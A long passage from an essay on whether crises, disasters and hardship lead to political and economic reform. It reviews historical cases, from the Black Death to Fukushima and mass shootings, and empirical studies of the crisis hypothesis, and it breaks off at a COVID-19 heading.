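Karl Marx expected capitalism to make workers' lives worse until they overthrew it, a prediction later writers called the immiseration thesis. Allen explains that Marx thought labour-saving machines would hold wages down even as output per worker surged. That was a fair description of Britain before 1840, but Marx published the first volume of *Capital* in 1867, when real wages had been rising for decades. Defenders reply that he mainly meant workers would fall behind their employers, which can happen while wages rise. Even his theory did not rely on misery alone, because he also thought that factories would bring workers together and that they would learn to organise there.

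The French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). He argued that France had been growing richer before 1789 and that the revolution was strongest around Paris, where the old restrictions on peasants had loosened most. In parts of the west, where the old order had survived best, peasants fought against the revolution. Tocqueville thought people endure a hardship while it seems inevitable and find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it. He concluded that a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform.

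Yet people were also hungry in 1789, because the harvest of 1788 had failed and bread in Paris was extremely expensive by July. In 1962 the American sociologist James Davies combined the two ideas, proposing that revolutions are most likely when a long improvement ends in a short, sharp decline, because people's expectations keep rising after their incomes have stopped. His theory became known as the J-curve because living standards on a graph look like an upside-down J. His examples included the Russian Revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. Britain in 1866 also fits the theory quite well, since a sudden financial crisis had followed 25 years of rising wages.

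Davies chose his main cases because a revolution had happened, which is selection on the outcome. The United States had no revolution when the Great Depression followed the rapid growth of the 1920s. Expectations are also hard to measure, so a defender can draw the line for them wherever it fits the theory.

In 1972 David Snyder and Charles Tilly tested the link between hardship and revolt in France, using every year from 1830 to 1960 instead of a few famous ones. They compared the amount of collective violence each year with food prices and industrial production. Neither how bad conditions were nor how much they had recently worsened predicted violence. Political events such as elections and government repression predicted it better. Davies objected that prices and production are poor measures of what people feel, which is true, but his own theory also needs some measure of what people feel.

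Results like these encouraged sociologists to study how movements start. In 1977 John McCarthy and Mayer Zald argued that there is nearly always enough discontent to support a protest movement, but that the supply of money, members, skilled organisers and outside allies varies. This resource mobilisation theory explains why hungry people often do nothing while better-off people march. It fits the factory campaigns and the reform leagues of the 1860s. The Chartists are harder to explain, since they were well organised and still failed, probably because the government had enough soldiers and had kept the middle class on its side. The Swing rioters had hardly any organisation, yet they seem to have changed an election, although other people benefited.

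### The Black Death in western and eastern Europe

Between 1347 and 1351 the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. In England, employers had to compete for the surviving workers. The government tried to hold wages at their old level by law, but by the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's pay bought roughly twice as much as before the plague. Serfdom, under which peasants owed their lord unpaid work and could not leave without permission, had almost disappeared from England by 1500. Workers had gained power because there were fewer of them, whereas many people fear that AI will reduce workers' power by making labour easy to replace.

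Scarcity makes workers more valuable, but a lord who can force them to stay does not have to pay them more. In much of eastern Europe, lords who were short of labour made it harder for peasants to leave. From the late fifteenth century, lords in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia restricted peasants' movement and demanded more unpaid work. Russia's law code of 1649 tied peasants to the land permanently.

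The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that the outcome depended on how well peasants could resist. Villages in western Germany had long managed their own fields and fought their lords over rents and rights for centuries. In the east, lords had founded many villages during a later wave of settlement, and Brenner thought peasants there had less practice acting together. Heide Wunder, a historian of Prussia, replied that eastern villages had strong institutions of their own. If Wunder is right, something else must have caused the difference in outcomes.

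A rival explanation is based on trade and towns. Western cities bought more and more grain from the Baltic in the sixteenth century, which made forced labour on eastern estates more profitable. In the west, a serf who ran away could often find work in a nearby town. A 2011 model by Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky includes both effects: labour scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, and discourages it by giving them better alternatives. This explanation fits Poland better than Russia, where the state tied peasants to the land although the country exported little grain.

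The two regions also may not have suffered the same shock. In 2022 Adam Izdebski and colleagues used ancient pollen to trace changes in farming after the plague. They found that it declined sharply in places such as Scandinavia and central Italy but continued to expand in Poland. If few Poles died, Polish serfdom is not evidence of what happens when a plague makes labour scarce. Even where many people died, lords in the east did not complete the new restrictions until more than a century later, so other causes had time to intervene.

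### Does it take a catastrophe to reduce inequality?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that only four things have ever greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilisation wars, violent revolutions, the collapse of states and deadly plagues. The two world wars are his strongest evidence. In Japan, the richest 1% received about 20% of income in 1938 and about 6% in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing had wiped out much of their wealth. Like Olson's account of Germany and Japan, Scheidel's depends on violence destroying what the powerful had built up. He accepts that most wars and epidemics did not reduce inequality for long, so his claim is that a catastrophe is necessary but not sufficient for a large reduction.

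A single large, peaceful fall in inequality would refute that claim, and Victorian Britain may have had one. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates in which the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Britain had no revolution and fought no war on its own soil in those years. However, the economic historian Charles Feinstein disputed the data, and incomes in this period are hard to measure.

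Sweden is a stronger counterexample to Scheidel's theory. It stayed out of both world wars, but the share of income going to the richest 1% fell for most of the twentieth century, including the peaceful 1960s and 1970s. Scheidel answers that the wars still forced Sweden to arm itself and raise taxes. That may explain how the fall began, but strong unions and long-serving Social Democratic governments explain the later decades more directly. Also, if the threat of a war elsewhere counts, it is hard to find any twentieth-century country that could refute the theory.

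Plagues have also had different effects at different times. Guido Alfani, who studies old tax records, found that wealth in northern Italy became more equal after the Black Death. The plague of 1630 killed roughly a third of the people in the same region, but inequality there hardly changed. Alfani attributes the difference to inheritance rules. After the Black Death, heirs divided and sold many large estates, so over the following centuries rich families adopted rules that kept their property together.

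## Do studies of many crises find that reform follows?

James Davies found that revolutions follow a sudden decline partly because he picked cases that had ended in revolution. Much of the evidence for the crisis hypothesis in economics has the same weakness. Since the 1990s economists have tried to avoid it by collecting data on hundreds of crises, including those that no reform followed. Their results vary with the kind of crisis and the kind of reform, and several studies find no effect or the opposite effect.

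### Making the claim testable

In 1996 the economist Dani Rodrik argued that the crisis hypothesis was nearly impossible to disprove, since a defender could always say that a crisis without reform was not yet severe enough. He also found it unsurprising that reform follows crisis, because people want new policies when they think the present ones have failed, and a crisis is an extreme failure.

Allan Drazen replied that it was still puzzling why countries so often wait to reform until things are very bad, when things were already bad. Easterly and Drazen turned this into a prediction that very bad conditions lead to more reform than moderately bad ones. The prediction would be false if countries with 3,000% inflation reformed no more often than countries with 30%, and nobody could then defend the hypothesis by saying that 3,000% was too mild.

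A test also has to avoid selection on the outcome, which can mislead even when most reforms did follow a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher divides the history of several countries into 100 five-year periods:

| | Reform | No reform | Share with reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period after a crisis | 14 | 42 | 25% |
| Calm period | 11 | 33 | 25% |

Most of the reforms in the "Reform" column followed a crisis, but crises were also more common than calm periods, so that column alone doesn't show that reform is more likely after a crisis. The 42 crises that changed nothing don't show the opposite, because most calm periods changed nothing either.

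Crises can be so common that most reforms would follow one by chance. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) covers 70 countries between 1973 and 2006, and 56% of its yearly observations fall in the year a financial crisis began or the four years after it.

Mahmalat and Curran's review of 19 papers on the crisis hypothesis describes two studies of privatisation. Campos and Esfahani (1996) looked at 24 developing countries and found that an economic downturn had preceded the reform of state-owned companies in about 80% of cases. Banerjee and Munger (2004) found that a serious economic crisis had preceded every privatisation they examined. To judge whether crises lead to reform, we also need to know how often the same countries had a downturn and did not reform their state companies.

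In an early test of Drazen and Grilli's idea that crises can be beneficial, Bruno and Easterly (1996) compared developing countries that had stopped high inflation with countries that had never had it. The first group ended up with smaller deficits. But the comparison leaves out countries that had high inflation and failed to stop it, the cases most likely to contradict the hypothesis.

### Extreme inflation

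Easterly and Drazen avoided this by grouping countries by their inflation at one date, whether or not they later stabilised, and checking inflation in the same countries five years later. By then, median inflation was lower in the countries that had started with extreme inflation than in those that had started with moderately high inflation. The extreme group would be expected to improve somewhat anyway, since an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a less bad one, but that alone would not have brought its median below that of the moderately high group.

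Mahmalat and Curran point out that this pattern, like the one for the black market premium, appeared almost only at values above 1,000%. Inflation that high means prices rise more than elevenfold in a year. Most countries never experience this, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary crises.

Easterly and Drazen inferred reform from better economic performance. This is fairly reasonable for inflation, because a government can rarely end a hyperinflation without changing how it pays its bills. The inference is less reliable for growth, because a good harvest or a rise in export prices can make a country look reformed even if its policies haven't changed. Easterly and Drazen suggested that foreign aid might help explain why large deficits and falling incomes showed no similar pattern. If donors help a government through a bad period, it has less reason to change its policies.

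Two other studies in the review looked at less extreme conditions. Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) counted a country as in crisis if its inflation or budget deficit was in the worst 25% of their sample, which meant inflation above about 14% or a deficit above 4.75% of national income. Countries in these crises were more likely to bring inflation or the deficit down decisively than countries with milder problems, especially if a new government had just taken office and faced few checks on its power. This supports the hypothesis at levels of inflation and deficits that many countries reach, although Easterly and Drazen had found no such pattern for deficits.

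Pitlik and Wirth (2003) divided the recent history of 123 countries into periods of deep crisis, medium crisis and no crisis. For crises of economic growth, they found the most liberalisation in deep crises and the least in medium ones, with calm periods in between. The limited reform in medium crises would fit the war-of-attrition model, in which two groups can put up with mild inflation forever, but the model does not explain why calm periods saw more reform than medium crises. One reason for caution is that Pitlik and Wirth measured reform with an index of economic freedom that includes stable prices. A country that recovers from high inflation gains points on this index even if it changes none of its other rules.

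### Payments crises, banking crises and revolutions

Abiad and Mody (2005) studied financial reform in 35 countries from 1973 to 1996. They scored each country on six kinds of financial policy, including controls on interest rates, barriers to new banks and restrictions on moving money across borders. Governments tended to liberalise after a balance-of-payments crisis, in which a country runs short of foreign currency and has to devalue or ask for a rescue. They tended to tighten controls after a banking crisis. Recessions and high inflation had no clear effect.

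The contrast has a plausible explanation. A country that has run out of foreign currency needs to borrow from abroad, and lenders often want it to open its markets. When banks fail, the government may have to take them over, and voters whose savings bankers have just lost are unlikely to want fewer rules for banks.

Other economists have questioned these findings. When Huang (2009) added a measure of each country's institutional quality and allowed for shocks that hit several countries at once, some of Abiad and Mody's results no longer held. Zandberg, de Haan and Elhorst (2012) repeated Huang's analysis with data on 62 countries and did not find the effect of institutional quality that Huang had reported.

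Hallerberg and Scartascini (2015) also found that banking crises made reform less likely. They studied 17 Latin American countries between 1990 and 2005, and counted a reform when a country adopted a legal limit on debt, deficits or spending, changed the procedure for writing the budget, or made the budget easier for outsiders to follow. They explained that a government that needs money quickly has little capacity left for redesigning its institutions. The effect of debt crises is less clear from Mahmalat and Curran's account, because their table lists debt crises as making reform more likely, while their text groups them with banking crises as making it less likely.

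Economic crises may matter less for reform than political ones. Campos, Hsiao and Nugent (2010), in *Crises, What Crises?*, compared the two in about 100 countries between 1960 and 2000. They measured economic crises by the largest one-year fall in output, the number of years of currency crisis and the current account balance. They measured political crises by revolutions and assassinations, how long the regime had lasted, and how divided the country's politics were. The reforms they looked at were opening trade and loosening labour laws.

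Political crises predicted both trade and labour market liberalisation better than economic crises did. They made trade liberalisation more likely but often made labour market liberalisation less likely. Economic crises had weak effects and more often held reform back than helped it. In an earlier version of the paper, Campos and colleagues reported that the effects also differed between regions of the world and between measures of crisis.

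Tornell (1998) studied 108 countries and found that trade reform followed in 60% of cases when an economic and a political crisis coincided, compared with 27% when there was only an economic crisis. Part of this gap may come from how Tornell measured reform. He counted a reform either when a country removed trade barriers or when its trade grew by more than 7% relative to the size of its economy. A severe devaluation shrinks an economy's size in dollars but may hardly change the value of exports sold in dollars, so trade can grow relative to the economy without any reform.

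These findings make it harder to isolate the effect of an economic crisis. A crisis often brings down the government, and new governments tend to find reform easier in their first months in office. Even if a crisis led to reform by bringing down the government, the groups resisting reform may have lost an election rather than given in because delay had become too painful. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations unless they account for changes of government.

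### What happened after 306 financial crises

Gokmen and colleagues used more data than most earlier studies. Their list had 306 crises: 107 banking crises, 106 years or spells of inflation above 20%, and 93 defaults on government debt at home or abroad. They followed seven indices of economic policy, each running from 0 (heavy government control) to 1 (free markets).

Gokmen and colleagues compared each country's change in policy after a crisis with the change over the same years in countries that were not in the aftermath of one. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because countries all over the world were liberalising in these decades, so policies would have been more liberal after almost any event. The researchers also checked whether policy had already been changing differently in countries that later had a crisis, and mostly found that it had not.

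The figures below show how much higher or lower each index was in the five years beginning with the crisis. An asterisk marks a result unlikely to arise by chance.

| Area of policy | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 0.005 | −0.014 |
| Tariffs on trade | 0.014 | 0.012 |
| Payments for trade (current account) | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| Telephone and electricity markets | −0.014 | −0.012 |
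| Banking | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| Stock and bond markets | −0.004 | −0.064* |
| Investment across borders (capital account) | −0.028 | −0.080* |

In democracies, none of the seven results is distinguishable from zero, but the estimates are fairly precise. Their standard errors imply that a crisis is unlikely to have raised any of the seven indices by more than about 0.04, so large reforms in the expected direction cannot have been the typical response. A small effect in the other direction is harder to rule out, since five of the seven estimates are negative.

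Autocracies moved away from free markets in four areas. Gokmen and colleagues think autocrats fear being overthrown after a crisis and protect powerful businesses to keep their support. The researchers found that demonstrations against the government and public hostility to markets both increased. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, frightened rulers make concessions to the poor, but in this account the concessions go to companies that already have influence.

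They suggest that opposing pressures lead to a stalemate in democracies. After a crisis, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in trouble and often asks for liberalisation in return, is more likely to become involved, but the government is also more likely to be unstable. Mian and colleagues (2014) had earlier found that politics becomes more polarised after financial crises, which may block financial-sector reform. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, took account of whether the government was left-wing or right-wing, and also found little evidence that crises generally lead to reform.

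Gokmen and colleagues treated 25% inflation and 2,500% inflation as the same event. If only the second leads to reform, their average would obscure that effect, so their findings do not refute Easterly and Drazen.

### When a stricter law counts as a failure to reform

In nearly all of these studies, "reform" means liberalisation. A country's score on the index rises when it lowers tariffs or sells its state airline, and falls when it restricts speculative lending from abroad, even if the new law is deliberate, popular and lasts fifty years. A similar index for medicines would count the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 as a reversal, because it stopped companies from selling new drugs freely.

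The reversals that studies find after crises may therefore be reforms of another sort. Some of the retreat that Gokmen and colleagues recorded was probably protection for well-connected companies, as they argue, and some may have been regulation that the crisis had shown to be necessary. The index cannot separate the two. Better supervision does raise a country's banking score, but the same score also reflects things like privatisation and interest rate controls.

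Galasso (2014) is more helpful here because it reports the type of change. In 25 wealthy countries between 1975 and 2008, economic crises led to fewer privatisations and more financial regulation. Parties also departed from their usual positions. During crises, right-wing governments regulated financial markets, perhaps to avoid seeming too close to bankers, while left-wing governments privatised. An average over all governments and policies would therefore show much less change than crises caused.

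*Tax Policies after Crises* (Fuest, Gründler and colleagues, 2022) examined tax policy after 217 crises in 22 countries between 1962 and 2014. Unlike most work by economists in this field, it included natural disasters. There were 29, and each did damage worth at least about 1% of national income, which is roughly what the 2005 hurricanes, including Katrina, cost the United States.

In a sample of 217 crises, governments tended to raise taxes after financial crises, natural disasters and deep recessions, almost always within a year. They mainly raised corporate and value-added taxes after financial crises, and personal income taxes after natural disasters. Ordinary recessions had no clear effect. Because they made up most of the sample, the combined result for all crises was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, which could wrongly suggest that crises do not affect taxes.

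It is unclear whether these tax rises count as reform. After an earthquake killed about 17,000 people in north-western Turkey in 1999, the government introduced a package that included a one-off income tax and higher charges on mobile phones and petrol. Fuest and colleagues code this as a major tax increase. But a one-off tax is not a lasting change, and paying to rebuild after an earthquake is easier than enforcing rules that keep buildings from collapsing in the next one.

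The best recent support for the crisis hypothesis comes from an IMF study, *The Needle in the Haystack* (2018), by Romain Duval, Davide Furceri and Jakob Miethe. They used a list of major changes to labour and product market rules in rich countries, compiled largely from the OECD's regular surveys of each economy. They then tested many possible causes in different combinations to see which ones predicted reform regardless of the other factors included. Economic crises did so across many areas of reform. Pressure from abroad also mattered in some areas, and countries were more likely to reform when others were reforming too.

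This conflicts with earlier work on similar countries. Galasso found no link between crises and reform of labour or product markets, and Høj and colleagues (2006) found that product market reforms in general were more likely in good economic times. The IMF study may have measured reform better because it looked for large, identifiable reforms, whereas an index also picks up many small adjustments. But it covers only liberalisation in rich democracies, so it doesn't show whether crises make protective laws more likely.

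### Why the results conflict

Mahmalat and Curran reviewed 19 papers that used 44 measures of crisis between them. Of these measures, 32 used a fixed threshold, and the choice of threshold can change the result. Abiad and Mody set the threshold for an inflation crisis at 50% and found that such crises had no effect on financial reform, while two papers by Agnello and colleagues (2015) set it at 20% and found an effect. None of these economists had a strong reason for choosing one threshold over the other.

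One alternative is to compare a country with its own past. Lora and Olivera (2004) measured how far average income in Latin American countries had fallen below its previous peak. This was their best predictor of reform, and it was associated with freer trade, privatisation and looser labour laws. The measure is similar to the idea behind Davies's J-curve, that people judge hardship against what they have come to expect. However, the data covered 1985 to 1995, when governments across the region were liberalising after a shared debt crisis and partly copying each other. With so many countries reforming at once, it is difficult to tell how much each one was responding to its own losses.

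Researchers usually look for reform within about five years of a crisis, which excludes many unrelated reforms but also misses slow ones. With Gokmen and colleagues' five-year window, the Federal Reserve Act would fall in a calm period after the panic of 1907 and count as evidence against the crisis hypothesis. Reforms of health care, labour law and other institutions that affect many people are likely to be slow, so a short window probably misses more of the important reforms than of the minor ones.

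The reform indices may be poor. Babecký and Campos (2011) collected more than 500 estimates of how reform affects economic growth and found that they centred on zero. One explanation they offered was that the indices rely on subjective judgements and tend to miss reversals. If so, some studies that found no effect after a crisis may have missed a real one. But this doesn't justify dismissing every negative result, because the same indices detected reversals in autocracies.

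Mahmalat and Curran conclude that researchers should look more closely at how people perceive a crisis and what they expect to lose from a reform. To avoid Rodrik's objection, researchers would have to measure these perceptions before the reform happens, for instance with opinion polls.

The review does report one fairly consistent result, which is that none of seven estimates from three papers showed a significant effect of large government deficits on reform. A deficit can continue for years without hurting anyone who could end it, at least until lenders refuse to lend. So it can alarm economists well before most people would say the country is in crisis.

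There is reasonably good evidence that extreme inflation leads to stabilisation, and weaker evidence that running out of foreign currency leads governments to open their financial systems. The evidence doesn't support the general claim that economic crises make liberalisation more likely. Most of these studies also contain very little about safety laws, the main source of the popular belief in reform through disaster.

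### How Congress voted after five disasters

The economist Matthew Kahn tested whether disasters make individual politicians more willing to vote for protective laws. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* uses 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, had selected the votes and identified which side was better for the environment. Fifteen of the votes came soon after one of the five disasters whose news coverage Kahn had traced, and dealt with the same danger as that disaster.

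Kahn compared how each member voted on those bills and amendments with how the same member voted on other environmental questions in the same year. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster-related votes, and about two points more likely not to vote. If the disasters had shocked Congress into action, members should have been more likely to take the environmental side on those votes.

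Results varied widely around this average. Support was 15 points higher than usual on votes related to Love Canal and 27 points lower on those related to Chernobyl. The environmental side won eight of the fifteen votes, but only one of the seven on nuclear power. In a press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007), Kahn said, "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress". After a disaster, members who received no corporate campaign money were nearly six points more likely than usual to support the environmental side, while those who relied heavily on corporate money became less likely to do so.

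Kahn argues that a disaster can lead to a new law even when members of Congress seem less likely to vote for environmental bills afterwards, because the bills themselves change. After a disaster, the strongest environmentalists in Congress see an opportunity and propose stricter rules than they would in an ordinary year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mild oil spill bill would normally get 60% of the vote and a strict one 40%. A spill raises support for the strict bill to 55%, so its sponsors bring it to a vote and it passes. Compared with the 60% that milder environmental bills are getting that year, support seems to have fallen by 5 points, even though the spill raised support for the strict bill by 15.

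Some evidence supports this explanation. Members who sponsored the post-disaster bills had taken the environmental side in about 73% of their votes, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills. When Kahn took the sponsor's record into account, using slightly fewer years of data, most of the fall in support disappeared and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero. The sponsor's record is a crude measure of a bill's strictness, but it is hard to think of a better one that would work for hundreds of bills.

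The choice of votes also matters, because the League of Conservation Voters leaves out most questions on which nearly everyone agrees. In November 1989 the House passed its oil spill bill by 375 votes to 5. That vote is not among the fifteen, but four votes on amendments to the bill are. In one of them, members voted 213 to 207 to remove the limit on what a company would have to pay if it had caused a spill through negligence. The next day, a similar amendment lost by 197 votes to 185. Almost everyone had accepted that there would be a law, and members were arguing over how strict it should be, much as Congress had over the drug bill in 1938.

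Kahn's results describe how members vote once a disaster has put a bill in front of them, so they do not contradict the claim that disasters make new laws more likely. To test that claim, we would need to compare years with and without disasters, including little-known ones. Kahn mentions one, a 1986 chemical spill at Basel that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine, but excludes it because it received little coverage.

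The study's closest thing to a before-and-after test is a pair of House votes on nuclear liability. In 1975 the House voted on whether to remove a cap on what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. It voted on a similar proposal in 1987, after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Among members who voted both times, 25 switched from supporting greater liability to opposing it, and only five switched the other way. The two proposals were not identical, and a stricter one could lose votes even if members had become more worried about reactors. Still, if the two accidents had made these members more willing to regulate nuclear power, we would expect to see it in this vote.

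## Why do some disasters change the law while others do not?

Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 are the only nuclear accidents with the highest rating on the international scale. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding treaties. After Fukushima they agreed only on a voluntary plan, although Japan and Germany changed their own laws a great deal. Averages over many crises cannot explain this difference. Comparing disasters of the same kind helps, because the danger, the industry and the possible remedies are roughly the same.

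### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and operators' mistakes partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission criticised both the plant's owner and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then tightened its rules on operator training, control rooms and emergency plans. In December the power companies set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. An accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all the companies, so each had a reason to want the others inspected.

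Birkland thought the accident had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill because its effects were intangible and nuclear politics was already polarised. That is fair if the result in question is a landmark act of Congress. But the regulator could change its rules without one, so counting new statutes would miss most of what happened.

Three Mile Island led to no treaty. The accident had harmed no other country, and the United States could fix the faults by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did begin to offer safety reviews on request, and in 1984 and 1985 it published voluntary guidelines on warning neighbours about a radiation leak and helping one another in an emergency.

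Those guidelines were useful after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later and Sweden pressed for an answer. No treaty had required it to warn anyone. The IAEA had lawyers and technical experts, the Soviet Union was already a member, and the guidelines gave it something to work from. By late September its members had adopted one convention on early notification and another on assistance.

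Under the two conventions, a country had to warn others of an accident and respond to requests for help, but it did not have to make any reactor safer. Governments did not agree on a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing one another's reports.

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. No treaty followed, even though the IAEA had more experience than it did after Chernobyl in 1986. This was probably because the agreements that demanded little of governments already existed. The remaining proposals, such as compulsory upgrades for old reactors, would have cost nuclear countries money and reduced their control over their own industries. Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor design, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration with no legal force. Much of the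 fallout had also landed in the Pacific, so few foreign governments had suffered the kind of harm that Chernobyl caused across Europe.

Japan's nuclear regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012, parliament replaced the regulator with a more independent one, which required reactors to meet new standards before restarting.

Germany had suffered no accident itself, but its government closed the oldest reactors within days of the Fukushima meltdowns, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. Germany had already passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before Fukushima. The country also had a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that was about to win a state election. The timing claim fits this case well, since the disaster returned Germany to a policy it had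 adopted nine years earlier. France, which got about three quarters of its electricity from reactors, kept them after the same disaster.

### Two oil spills

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in March 1989. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well leaked for 87 days, releasing more than ten times as much oil. Congress passed the bigger law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, so the size of a disaster alone does not determine the response.

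After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress ended its fourteen-year deadlock by passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised the limits on what a polluter had to pay, provided a fund for cleaning up spills and required new tankers to have double hulls. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the House of Representatives passed a bill on drilling safety and liability by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2012 Congress passed a law that sent most of the water pollution fines to the Gulf states for restoration and economic recovery, but the law did not make drilling safer.

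The executive branch did more. The Obama administration broke up the agency that had both collected oil revenue and policed safety, and it issued stricter rules for wells. A later administration loosened those rules, which it could do without Congress's approval.

Birkland attributes the 1990 act to public outrage at highly visible damage, but a lack of outrage cannot explain why the outcome was different in 2010, when television showed live video of the leak for weeks. By then the 1990 act was already in force. It made BP responsible for the cleanup, and BP also agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims, so people on the Gulf coast had less need of a new law. Party politics had also changed. The House passed its oil spill bill almost unanimously in 1989, which was hard to imagine by 2010.

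A third possibility is that Congress lacked a mature proposal. It had argued over tanker spills since the 1970s but had paid much less attention to deep-water drilling, and President Obama had announced plans to expand offshore drilling three weeks before the explosion. Alaska and the Gulf states both depended on oil jobs, so that dependence doesn't easily explain the different outcomes. Two spills are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

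### Mass shootings

In March 1996, a man with legally owned handguns killed 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, Scotland. A local campaign collected more than 700,000 signatures for a ban on handguns. The official inquiry recommended milder restrictions, but the Conservative government banned most handguns, and its Labour successor banned nearly all the rest by the end of 1997.

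Six weeks after Dunblane, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within twelve days, the Australian states had agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and register every gun, and the government later bought back about 650,000 weapons. The proposals predated the shooting. A national meeting on gun laws had failed in 1987, and the premier of New South Wales, Barrie Unsworth, then predicted that reform would take a massacre in Tasmania.

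In December 2012, a gunman at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut killed 20 children and six adults. The following April, 54 senators supported wider background checks on gun buyers, but the proposal failed because Senate rules required 60 votes. The victims at Dunblane were similar in number and age, so it is hard to explain the different outcomes by how shocking the crimes were. Australian and British gun owners also protested, but the main parties in both countries supported stricter laws, while American gun owners had a powerful party to turn to. In June 2022, after shootings in Buffalo, New York, and Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed a modest law that included stricter checks on buyers under 21.

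Most American gun law comes from the states, which allows a much better test. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, collected 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all 50 states between 1990 and 2014. They compared legislation before and after 169 mass shootings, using states without a shooting as the comparison. A shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state by about 15% the next year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. What happened next depended on which party controlled the legislature:

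| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | +48% | +11%, could be chance |
| Gun laws enacted | +32% | +7%, could be chance |
| Laws that loosened gun rules | +115% | No clear change |
| Laws that tightened gun rules | No clear change | No clear change |

Shootings do change state laws, despite the usual complaint that they change nothing. In Republican states, the number of laws loosening gun rules roughly doubled after shootings. Supporters of these laws argued that armed citizens could stop an attacker. For instance, a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, and the next year the state passed a law letting teachers carry guns.

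The results on tightening and loosening are less certain than those on the number of bills. Luca and colleagues paid people to classify each law from a summary, and the two readers of each law disagreed on nearly half of them, which left only 37% of the laws for this part of the analysis. Their method cannot detect the effect of a shooting that changes laws equally across the country. The deadliest shootings may also have a different effect. After those with ten or more deaths, both Republican and Democratic legislatures passed more laws tightening gun rules, though this result comes from only 11 cases. Parkland, which came after the study period, fits this pattern. Within a month, Florida's Republican legislature had raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21.

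Mass shootings caused about 0.13% of American gun deaths in the period studied. Luca and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that one death in a mass shooting prompts as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. This supports the idea that vividness gets a problem onto the agenda. But the politicians in power then decide how to respond, and they mostly pass laws they already wanted.

Organisation may explain part of the difference between the parties. Luca and colleagues cite research that found gun-control groups had less than a tenth as many members as the National Rifle Association. Poliquin expects this to change. He told UCLA Anderson Review that supporters of stricter laws were now better informed and better prepared to offer specific proposals whenever guns made the news. Their opponents are organised too, and more than 400 cities and towns have passed resolutions against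 enforcing new restrictions.

### Earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland found that organisation plays a similar role in natural disasters. An earthquake and a hurricane can do equal damage, but he concluded that earthquakes create much stronger pressure for prevention. Reda, in *Birkland Book Shows the Potential for Turning Disaster into Good Public Policy*, attributes this to scientists who work on earthquakes long before they happen. When one strikes, they are ready to explain which buildings failed and what the rules should say. After the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, California restricted building on active faults and set stricter standards for hospitals.

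Meteorologists forecast hurricanes, but there was, in Birkland's words, "no discernible advocacy coalition" to demand prevention. Without one, politicians mostly funded cleanup and rebuilding. Birkland also found that disasters affecting more people did not put more pressure on officials to act, though one might expect them to in a democracy.

Another explanation is that people can flee a hurricane, which forecasters see coming for days, but an earthquake gives almost no warning. Strong buildings are therefore the main way to save lives in an earthquake, and we would expect policy to reflect that. Hurricanes have sometimes led to prevention too. After Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes in 1992, Florida developed a stricter statewide building code, though it did not take effect until 2002.

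Prevention can also lose its advocates. In the 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) encouraged towns to reduce damage before disasters struck, for example by moving buildings off flood plains. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* describes how the Bush administration ended the agency's main community programme in 2001. After the terrorist attacks that September, Congress moved FEMA into the new Department of Homeland Security and took away its preparedness work.

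Birkland thinks the September 11 attacks revealed no major fault in emergency management, because rescuers in New York and at the Pentagon responded reasonably well. The FBI and the CIA were more relevant to preventing another attack, but they had more political power and stayed out of the new Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed FEMA. A disaster can therefore lead to reform of the institution least able to resist it. Congress gave FEMA its preparedness work back in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina.

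### COVID-19

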